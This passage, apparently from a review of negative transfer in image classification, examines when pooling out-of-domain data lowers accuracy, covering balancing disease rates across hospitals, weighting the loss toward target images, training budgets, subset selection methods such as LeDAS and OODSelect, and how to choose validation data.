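The balanced pool beat the unbalanced one in 45 of the 47 harmful settings, but it also beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those. In the 61 settings where pooling had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy 26 times, probably because it discarded useful images. After balancing, adding a second hospital still hurt in about 20% of all 108 settings, compared with 43% before.

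Balancing helped most when the disease rates were very different. The mammography data can't be balanced, because the outside datasets have no normal scans to match.

Balancing disease rates across hospitals can also fail for a reason unrelated to lost data. Suppose a grey patch on an X-ray can come either from disease or from hospital B's scanner. Other signs that the image comes from B then make disease a less likely explanation for the patch, so knowing the hospital still helps the network predict disease, even if both hospitals have the same disease rate. According to the theory that Compton and colleagues cite, this can happen when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), where the network's features were worst at identifying the hospital, at 93% against 99%. That fits the theory, though it is only one disease.

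### Target images of only some classes

In the CLIP experiments of Kempf and colleagues, training on sketches of some objects could make a network worse at recognizing sketches of others. Banatt, Rajendran and Packer (2023), in *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training*, found a much larger effect of this kind. They studied a situation that is common in practice, where someone may have photographs of dogs but none of horses, and so uses sketches of horses instead.

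The simplest experiment used coloured digits, with green digits as the target domain. A network trained only on red digits from 5 to 9 correctly classified 97.2% of green digits from 5 to 9. Adding green digits from 0 to 4 to the training set reduced that accuracy to zero. Green had appeared only with the digits 0 to 4, so the network used the colour to rule out 5 to 9. It could still distinguish the shapes of 5 to 9, because it needed them to label the red digits.

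They repeated this on PACS and on VLCS, which has photographs of five object classes from four older datasets. The target domain supplied three of the seven classes in PACS and two of the five in VLCS, and another domain supplied the rest. The networks were ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, with five runs per setting. The table gives accuracy on target-domain images of the classes that the other domain supplied.

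| Target domain | Domain supplying the missing classes | Without target images | With target images of the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (PACS) | Photographs | 65.4% | 0.4% |
| Art (PACS) | Photographs | 60.0% | 27.7% |
| Photographs (PACS) | Art | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Photographs (PACS) | Sketches | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Caltech101 (VLCS) | LabelMe | 85.8% | 0.3% |
| LabelMe (VLCS) | SUN09 | 82.4% | 87.5% |
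| Average of all 12 PACS pairs | | 58.7% | 26.8% |
| Average of all 12 VLCS pairs | | 76.2% | 36.2% |

Accuracy on the missing classes fell in 23 of the 24 pairs. The comparison is a little unfair, because a network trained on only four PACS classes never predicts the other three and so has an easier task. A control experiment suggests that this matters little. With art as the target, Banatt and colleagues added the same three classes from a domain other than art, and accuracy mostly stayed close to what it was without them. Photographs, which look most like art, did some harm. The added images did more damage the closer they were to the target, which is the reverse of the usual account.

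The obvious remedy is to add target images of the missing classes. The harm began to fade once there were about 5–20% as many of these as images from the other domain, but by then the other domain's images added little. Banatt and colleagues tried seven specialised training methods on PACS, and six still left large drops in accuracy. The best, GroupDRO, gives more weight to whichever domain has the highest training loss. It cut the average drop from about 32 points to 12, but it requires a domain label for each training image.

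### Too little training

A training budget is the total number of times that a network sees an image, counting repeats. If the budget is fixed, adding images means that the network sees each original image less often. For example, a network trained on 30 photographs with a budget of 30,000 sees each photograph 1,000 times. If 2,970 sketches are added and the budget stays the same, it sees each photograph about 10 times. Accuracy on photographs could then fall because the network has barely trained on them, whatever the sketches look like.

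Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, show how much the budget can matter. In self-distillation, a network learns from unlabelled images by matching the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself on different views of the same image. They trained on either the full Maxar collection of 51 million satellite images or subsets of 0.75 million. They then froze the network and classified images from six other satellite datasets by their nearest neighbours in its embedding.

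At 50 million image presentations, training on the full collection gave an accuracy of 90.15%. Four subsets of 0.75 million images, each chosen by a different method, gave 91.9–92.2%. The network had seen each image in the full set about once and each image in a subset about 67 times. The full set may have scored lower because 50 million presentations were too few for it. The table gives results at larger budgets, with the random subset for comparison and a second measure from a linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings.

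| Presentations | Nearest neighbour, all images | Nearest neighbour, 0.75 million | Linear classifier, all images | Linear classifier, 0.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 90.15% | 92.02% | 91.27% | 93.09% |
| 100 million | 89.76% | 92.51% | 93.13% | 93.83% |
| 200 million | 89.12% | 92.24% | 93.06% | 93.83% |
| 400 million | 88.53% | 92.10% | 93.05% | 93.79% |

If too little training had caused the whole difference on Maxar, the difference should have shrunk with longer training. By the nearest-neighbour measure, it grew from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the network trained on all the data got worse. By the linear measure, it fell from 1.8 points to 0.7 and stayed there. So too little training explains at most part of the difference.

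The ImageNet results are consistent with extra data hurting when training is too short. Training on half of ImageNet beat training on all of it by 0.93 points at 20 million presentations, but trailed by 4.65 points at 100 million. The other 640,000 images helped once the model was trained for long enough.

These are single runs, and they do not separate the effect of using fewer images from that of repeating each image more often. They also compare random subsets of one collection, with no second domain. Still, they show that one comparison at one training budget is weak evidence of negative transfer. If the extra images hurt only because of the budget, the accuracy drop should shrink or reverse with longer training. If the drop persists after both networks have stopped improving, the images or their labels are a more likely cause.

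Too few training steps probably do not explain the X-ray results, because Compton and colleagues trained until the validation score stopped improving, usually well before their limit of 20,000 steps.

### Harm that an average hides

In the coloured-digit experiment, adding green digits from 0 to 4 to the training set slightly raised overall accuracy on green digits, even though accuracy on green digits from 5 to 9 fell to zero. A network trained only on red digits from 5 to 9 would get about 47% of all green digits right, since it can never answer with 0 to 4. Adding the green digits brought this to 49.8%.

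That case is easy to spot because the classes have names, but OODSelect, the search method from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, doesn't need them. The paper applies the method to X-rays, using 1,800 networks trained on four datasets and tested on MIMIC images. Over all these images, a network's accuracy on its own training domains correlated with its accuracy on MIMIC at 0.85.

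OODSelect found 50,000 of the 71,433 MIMIC images (70%) on which the correlation was −0.83, meaning that networks that looked better by the usual measure tended to do worse on these images. The correlation was checked on networks not used to choose the images, and random subsets of the same size kept the usual positive correlation. Networks that did better overall did worse on some groups of patients, such as those with diseases of the lining around the lungs.

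Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on most of the test set. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 78% on 700 test images and rises from 60% to 75% on the other 300. Overall accuracy then rises from 74.0% to 77.1%.

Selecting the test images farthest from the training set in CLIP's embedding space did not isolate these images, because the correlation usually remained positive on the selected set.

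The evidence is much weaker for changes of style. On PACS, with sketches as the test domain, OODSelect found a correlation of −0.30 on only about 250 of 3,929 images. The rank correlation on those images, which is less affected by a few unusual networks, was positive. The method also compares networks trained on the same domains, so it does not show that adding data caused the harm. It shows only that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on part of the test set falls sharply.

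### A test for each cause

To check whether a network uses an image's source as a clue to its label, researchers can first tabulate the label rates for each source. If the rates differ, they can train one network on the target source and another on the pool, then compare their accuracy on each combination of source and label. A network that uses the source as a clue will do worse on healthy patients from the hospital with the higher disease rate and on sick patients from the other hospital. Researchers can then equalise the rates and retrain, with a control pool cut at random to the same size. If balancing recovers the lost accuracy and the control does not, label rates are the likely cause.

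The change in a subgroup's share of the training set is, by itself, a poor guide to the change in its accuracy. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) compared these changes in intensive-care records and found a correlation of only −0.28 across nine combinations of subgroup and added source for Asian patients.

A classifier may be able to identify an image's source from the network's features, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans, shows why such a test also needs the same classifier to be run on an untrained network and on the raw images as controls.

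When nobody recorded where the images came from, the method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) may help. It applies the same small change to every training image and records which predictions flip. Predictions flip far more often for images that break a spurious correlation, because the network has fitted those images individually. On Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, rebalancing with these images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

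A table with a row for each class and a column for each domain will show which classes have no target-domain images. The test set needs target images of those classes, which may mean labelling a few dozen. If the model mostly labels photographs of horses as "dog" or "cat", the classes that do have training photographs, retraining without the target photographs will show whether accuracy on horses recovers.

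To test whether a short training budget is the cause, one can train both networks at two or more budgets, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and compare the loss at each. It also helps to count how many times each target image appears in training, and to try a longer run on the pooled set that keeps this count the same as in target-only training.

To check for hidden harm, it helps to choose the groups before looking at the results, by class, source and any other recorded feature such as scanner or age, and to report the change in accuracy for each group over several runs. Comparing it with the change between two sets of runs on identical data is useful because accuracy on small groups varies a lot by chance. OODSelect needs hundreds or thousands of trained networks, so it is rarely practical for a new dataset, but the subsets it found for standard benchmarks have been published.

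## Can the harm be predicted or prevented?

If the person training a network knows which images are out-of-domain, giving them less weight in the loss prevents much of the harm. Predicting before training whether a new source will lower accuracy is far less reliable. In a study of twelve hospitals, the best measure of distance between the hospitals' data explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another. Some methods published in 2026 train on part of ImageNet and do better on shifted test sets than training on all of it, but their gains probably don't come from avoiding harmful images.

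### The best weight in theory

De Silva and colleagues replace the pooled average with a weighted sum:

L(h) = α · (mean loss on the n target images) + (1 − α) · (mean loss on the m out-of-domain images).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 ignores the out-of-domain images, and setting α = n/(n + m) is plain pooling. With n = 30 photographs and m = 300 sketches, pooling gives α ≈ 0.09. At α = 0.5, each photograph counts ten times as much as each sketch.

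To find the best α, they start from the Ben-David bound on target error. Two of its terms depend on α:

4C · √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) + 2(1 − α)d.

C grows with the capacity of the family of classifiers, and d is the distance between the domains. The square-root term is smallest under pooling, and the other term disappears at α = 1. Write ρ for C/d, capacity divided by distance. If n is at least 4ρ², the sum is smallest at α = 1. Otherwise the best weight is

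α\* = n/(n + m) · (1 + √[m² / (4ρ²(n + m) − nm)]).

Suppose ρ = 5, n = 50 and m = 200. The fraction under the root is 40,000/(25,000 − 10,000), or 2.67, and its square root is 1.63. So α\* is 0.2 × 2.63, or about 0.53, compared with 0.2 under pooling. With α\* = 0.53, each target image counts about four and a half times as much as each out-of-domain image.

With the same ρ, the formula gives the extra data no weight once there are 100 target images, however many out-of-domain images there are. The weight falls gradually before that point. With m = 200, α\* is 0.81 at n = 80 and 0.99 at n = 99. Halving the distance between the domains doubles ρ, which raises the cut-off to 400 target images.

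The formula is a poor guide for neural networks because the bound behind it is loose. Networks are very flexible, so ρ should be large. For 100 target images and 2,000 out-of-domain images, ρ = 100 gives an α\* of about 0.06, which is close to pooling. In experiments with those numbers of images, the best weight was usually above 0.9. The formula also pushes α\* towards zero as out-of-domain images accumulate. With ρ = 5 and n = 50, α\* falls from 0.53 at m = 200 to 0.25 at m = 1,000.

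In the threshold example, squared bias plus variance is lowest when each target reading counts 1 + mΔ²/σ² times as much as each out-of-domain reading. With n = 100, m = 200, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6, that is about 6 times, so the target readings get 75% of the total weight instead of the 33% they get from pooling. Squared bias plus variance is then 0.75, compared with 1.00 for target-only training and 1.47 for pooling, so the 200 out-of-domain readings that did harm when pooled now help. As m grows, the target share levels off at about 72%.

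With the best weight, out-of-domain data can't do harm in this example, since we can always choose α = 1, which ignores that data. De Silva and colleagues calculated that with four target readings, the error fell steadily as m grew at every shift they tried.

### Weighted training of networks

For networks, De Silva and colleagues searched for the best α by trial and error. They compared plain pooling with both that α and α = 0.5, again using 100 target images for the CIFAR-10 tasks and 30 photographs for PACS.

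On PACS, α = 0.5 was enough to make the error on photographs trend downwards as they added sketches. They suggest that sketches and photographs are similar enough for a crude weight to work. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, where the added images show other classes, α = 0.5 did not do this. Searching for α lowered the error in all three pairs that they highlight:

- frog or horse, with birds and cats added
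- airplane or automobile, with frogs and horses added
- airplane or automobile, with ships and trucks added

The best values of α were mostly between 0.9 and 1. When the target task was bird or cat and the added images were ships and trucks, SmallConv's best α was about 0.99 or higher. With 2,000 ships and trucks, an α of 0.99 gives each of them about a two-thousandth of the weight of a bird or cat, which is close to leaving them out.

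De Silva and colleagues report that the best α rises with m but never reaches 1, and conclude that out-of-domain images always bring some benefit. Both results are partly due to how they searched for α. For each m, they tried ten values between the best α at the previous m and 1, leaving out 1 itself, so α could never fall or equal 1. The experiment is good evidence that a high α prevents the rise in error, but weak evidence that out-of-domain images, such as a truck labelled "cat", are worth keeping at all.

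A second change to the training procedure helped the weighting work. A random batch from a mostly out-of-domain pool contains few target images, so the network gets a noisy estimate of the target loss. In the DomainNet experiment, with 50 photographs, 500 other images and batches of 16, about a fifth of the batches would contain no photographs. De Silva and colleagues therefore filled a fixed share of each batch, 50% or 75%, with target images. With ships and trucks added to airplanes and automobiles, fixing the share made little difference at α = 0.5. At the best α, a 75% share gave the lowest error. At that share, a batch of 128 contains 96 target images, nearly the whole target set of 100.

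Data augmentation also worked better with weighting. Without domain labels, it had not stopped the error from rising. On the airplane-or-automobile task, augmentation with α = 0.5 was enough to make the error fall steadily as ships and trucks were added.

It is not obvious that weighting should work in large networks. If a network fits every training image perfectly, the loss is zero on both domains, so the same parameters are best for every α. De Silva and colleagues suggest that the loss never quite reaches zero. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Since p is always below 1, a small loss remains and α still affects it. This is plausible, though they did not test it. Weighting also changes which images the network fits first, which could matter if training stops after a fixed number of passes.

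Weighted training requires a domain label for every image and a held-out set of target images to choose α. Someone who adds a folder of sketches to a folder of photographs already has the domain labels. For a web collection, a style classifier like the one used to sort LAION could supply approximate labels.

### Deciding whether to add a source

Shen and colleagues looked for a way to decide before training whether to add a data source. They predicted which intensive-care patients would die, using records from 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor, which is 0.5 for guessing.

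Adding one source hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at one target hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another, so whether a source helps depends on the target as well as the source.

Their theory follows the divergence δ between the training set and the test data as sources are added one at a time. Adding source k cannot bring the training set closer to the test data if

δ(source k, test) ≥ δ(enlarged training set, test) + c · N/Nₖ,

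where N is the size of the enlarged set and Nₖ the size of the new source. The constant c is the difference between the average divergence of the separate sources and the divergence of their mixture. A source has to be farther from the test data than the enlarged set is, by a margin that is wider when the source is small.

Whether a source increases the divergence between the training set and the test data doesn't separate helpful sources from harmful ones. A training set from the target hospital is already about as close to the test data as possible, so almost any other source increases the divergence. Adding ImageNet photographs increased the training set's divergence from CIFAR-10 but still lowered the error, because the benefit of more data outweighed the effect of the divergence. The theory links divergence only to an upper bound on the error.

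Shen and colleagues then tried several practical measures of distance. Some compared the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races, or their death rates, and none predicted performance significantly. The others used a classifier trained to estimate the probability s that a record comes from the source hospital rather than the target hospital.

- The score is the average of s over the source's records. It is about 0.5 when the hospitals look alike and close to 1 when the classifier can easily tell them apart.
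- The divergence estimate is the average of log(s/(1 − s)) over the same records. If s is 0.8, such a record is about four times as common at the source as at the target.

The score was the best predictor of how AUC changed when Shen and colleagues trained on the source hospital instead of the target. Across pairs of hospitals, its correlation with that change was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Giving the classifier the patients' outcomes as well as their records made almost no difference.

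This correlation is for replacing the target data, but the question here is about adding to it. The changes in AUC from replacing and from adding had a correlation of 0.47. If distance predicts the effect of adding a source only through this link, the correlation between distance and that effect is about −0.14. The 0.47 is probably inflated, because both changes are measured from the same baseline, the AUC of the model trained on the target hospital, and any chance error in that baseline shifts both in the same direction.

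The score did better at ranking sources. At one hospital, training on its own data gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding the three farthest lowered it to 0.826, and adding the same amount of data from a mixture of hospitals left it at 0.842. Shen and colleagues show this comparison for only two target hospitals, and at the other one a neural network improved slightly even with the three farthest hospitals added. Both targets had the same three closest hospitals and shared two of the three farthest, one of which had a death rate of 1.9%, compared with 5–10% elsewhere. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which hospitals have useful records for any target.

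At the hospital where adding data from the closest hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, accuracy on the worst-served demographic group fell from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small group sizes, which is a likely explanation because the test set had only 400 patients.

This kind of score would probably work less well for images. Networks can tell image sources apart so easily, as the chest X-ray study showed, that most pairs of image domains would score close to 1 whether or not pooling them did any harm. A pilot experiment is slower but measures the effect directly. Someone with photographs and a new set of sketches can train on the photographs alone, then with a small sample of the sketches added, then with all of them added, and repeat each run several times. The small sample is worth testing because a source that lowers accuracy when all of it is added may still raise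 accuracy when only some of it is.

### Choosing training images without target labels

Weights and distances can't be computed without knowing what the test images will look like. Some methods instead choose training images using only the training set.

Zhang and colleagues added a small selector that uses the network's embeddings of each batch to pick a subset of images. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing images that are far apart from one another, so it learns to favor varied images. They tested it on birds and cats, training at 0° and 60° and testing at 135°, and on PACS, training on sketches and cartoons and testing on paintings. Selection raised the error with small training sets and lowered it with large ones. They report these results only as curves.

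Zhang and colleagues argue that variety widens the convex hull of the training domains. But selection can only remove images, so it cannot supply kinds of images the training set lacks. In their control, choosing images at random also beat plain training when the training set was large, so at least part of the gain did not depend on variety.

Two methods choose a new subset of ImageNet in each round of training, so they never discard an image for good. *Beyond Sample Hardness* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents LeDAS, which tracks each image's recent loss and whether that loss is falling or rising. It adds a bonus for images it has not chosen lately. Data Agent (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) favours images with a high loss and images on which the network's predictions are uncertain.

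The table shows the change in percentage points relative to training ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet. The percentages in the headings are the share of images used in each round. ImageNet-Hard contains images that are especially difficult for classifiers. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes, and its score measures how well the network's confidence separates them from ordinary images, rather than accuracy.

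| Test set | All of ImageNet | LeDAS, 50% | LeDAS, 80% | Data Agent, 60% | Data Agent, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 3.1% | −0.2 | +0.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-Hard | 14.6–14.7% | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-O | 13.2% | +3.1 | +3.2 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The most relevant gains here are on ImageNet-R, the set of renditions. Some of the improvement is general, since LeDAS with 80% of the images also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.4% to 77.5%.

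These gains probably don't come from far-pruning. LeDAS and Data Agent choose images by how the network is learning and never measure distance from the target. ImageNet also consists mostly of photographs from one source, so it contains few out-of-domain images to avoid.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Select*, offer a different explanation for such gains. Training on a random part of the data makes each weight update noisier, and this noise acts as regularization, making the network less likely to fit the quirks of its training set. In their analysis, the strength of the effect is proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of images used, so the effect is 19 times as strong at 5% as at 50%. Their method alternates between very small and nearly complete training sets. For an average budget of 30%, it makes three passes over 5% of the images, then one over 95%.

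Their test on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset, supports this. Full training gave 45.0% accuracy, and using a random half of the images in every pass gave 42.8%. The alternating schedule, with no rule for picking informative images, gave 45.9% on the same half budget and 47.8% on a 70% budget, so it beat full training without anyone identifying a harmful image. Adding a rule that chose the hardest images raised the two figures to 46.9% and 49.0%.

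Choosing training images by difficulty could make negative transfer worse. A truck labelled "cat" has a high loss, so a method that prefers hard images will tend to choose it. In tests on Tiny-ImageNet with 20% wrong labels, both LeDAS and Data Agent added a CLIP-based check that each image matched its label. Choosing by difficulty might help when the labels are right and the target images are scarce. With 30 photographs among 3,000 sketches, the photographs may stay hard for longer, and the method would then show them to the network more often. Neither study tested this case.

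Subsets that stay fixed throughout training do less well. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund et al., 2026) compared eleven ways of choosing a subset on four image datasets, using between 10% and 70% of the images. Training on all the images worked best in nearly every case. On NABirds, a dataset of bird species, the best 70% subset reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the full set. The only exceptions were on Spawrious, a benchmark with misleading backgrounds, where two subsets chosen by one method beat the full set by 0.4 points.

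Their own method uses a network that breaks each image down into visual features, such as a colour, a texture or a bird feeder. It gives a subset a score of

Σ log(1 + total strength of the feature in the subset),

summed over all the features. If each image shows a feature at strength 1, the first image with that feature adds 0.69 to the score and the tenth adds only 0.10. The method therefore prefers images with rare features, and a second term favours features that also occur in similar images. In a set of photographs with a few sketches, it might well keep the sketches, the opposite of what far-pruning against photographs would do. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 68.6% with a tenth of the images, compared with 52.3% for a random tenth. This suggests that rare images are useful when the target is unknown, even if some of them would hurt on a particular target.

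### What to validate on

Validation images are held back from training and used to choose between networks or settings. If they come from the mixed pool, they may not reveal negative transfer. For example, holding out a tenth of a pool of 30 photographs and 300 sketches gives 3 photographs and 30 sketches. A change to the training procedure that raises accuracy on sketches by 5 points and lowers it on photographs by 10 would then raise validation accuracy by 3.6 points on average, so it would probably be adopted even though it makes the classifier worse on photographs.

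The same can happen when choosing α. A pooled validation set has the same mix of domains as pooled training, so tuning α on it will tend to select a weight close to pooling, which would undo the benefit of weighting. LeDAS has a similar problem by design. It adjusts its selection rule according to how much the loss falls on the whole training set, so if most of that set were sketches, the rule would mainly suit sketches.

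Validation on the training domains can mislead even when nothing is wrong with the training. In the OODSelect study, choosing a network by its accuracy on the training domains would tend to select a poor one for most of the MIMIC X-rays.

Labelled target images solve this problem, but a small validation set gives a noisy estimate of error. With 100 held-out photographs and an error of about 30%, chance alone moves the measured error by 4 or 5 points. Telling a 40% error from a 44% error with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,200 photographs if the two networks make unrelated mistakes, and fewer if they mostly fail on the same pictures. Someone with 1,200 labelled photographs would probably do better to train on most of them, and would then need the sketches less.

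Cross-validation makes better use of a small target set. One can split 100 photographs into five groups of 20, train on four groups plus the sketches, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used for testing once. After choosing α this way, one trains a final network on all 100 photographs and the sketches. Trying ten values of α takes 50 training runs, which is practical for a network the size of SmallConv but requires far too much computation for a CLIP network trained from scratch.
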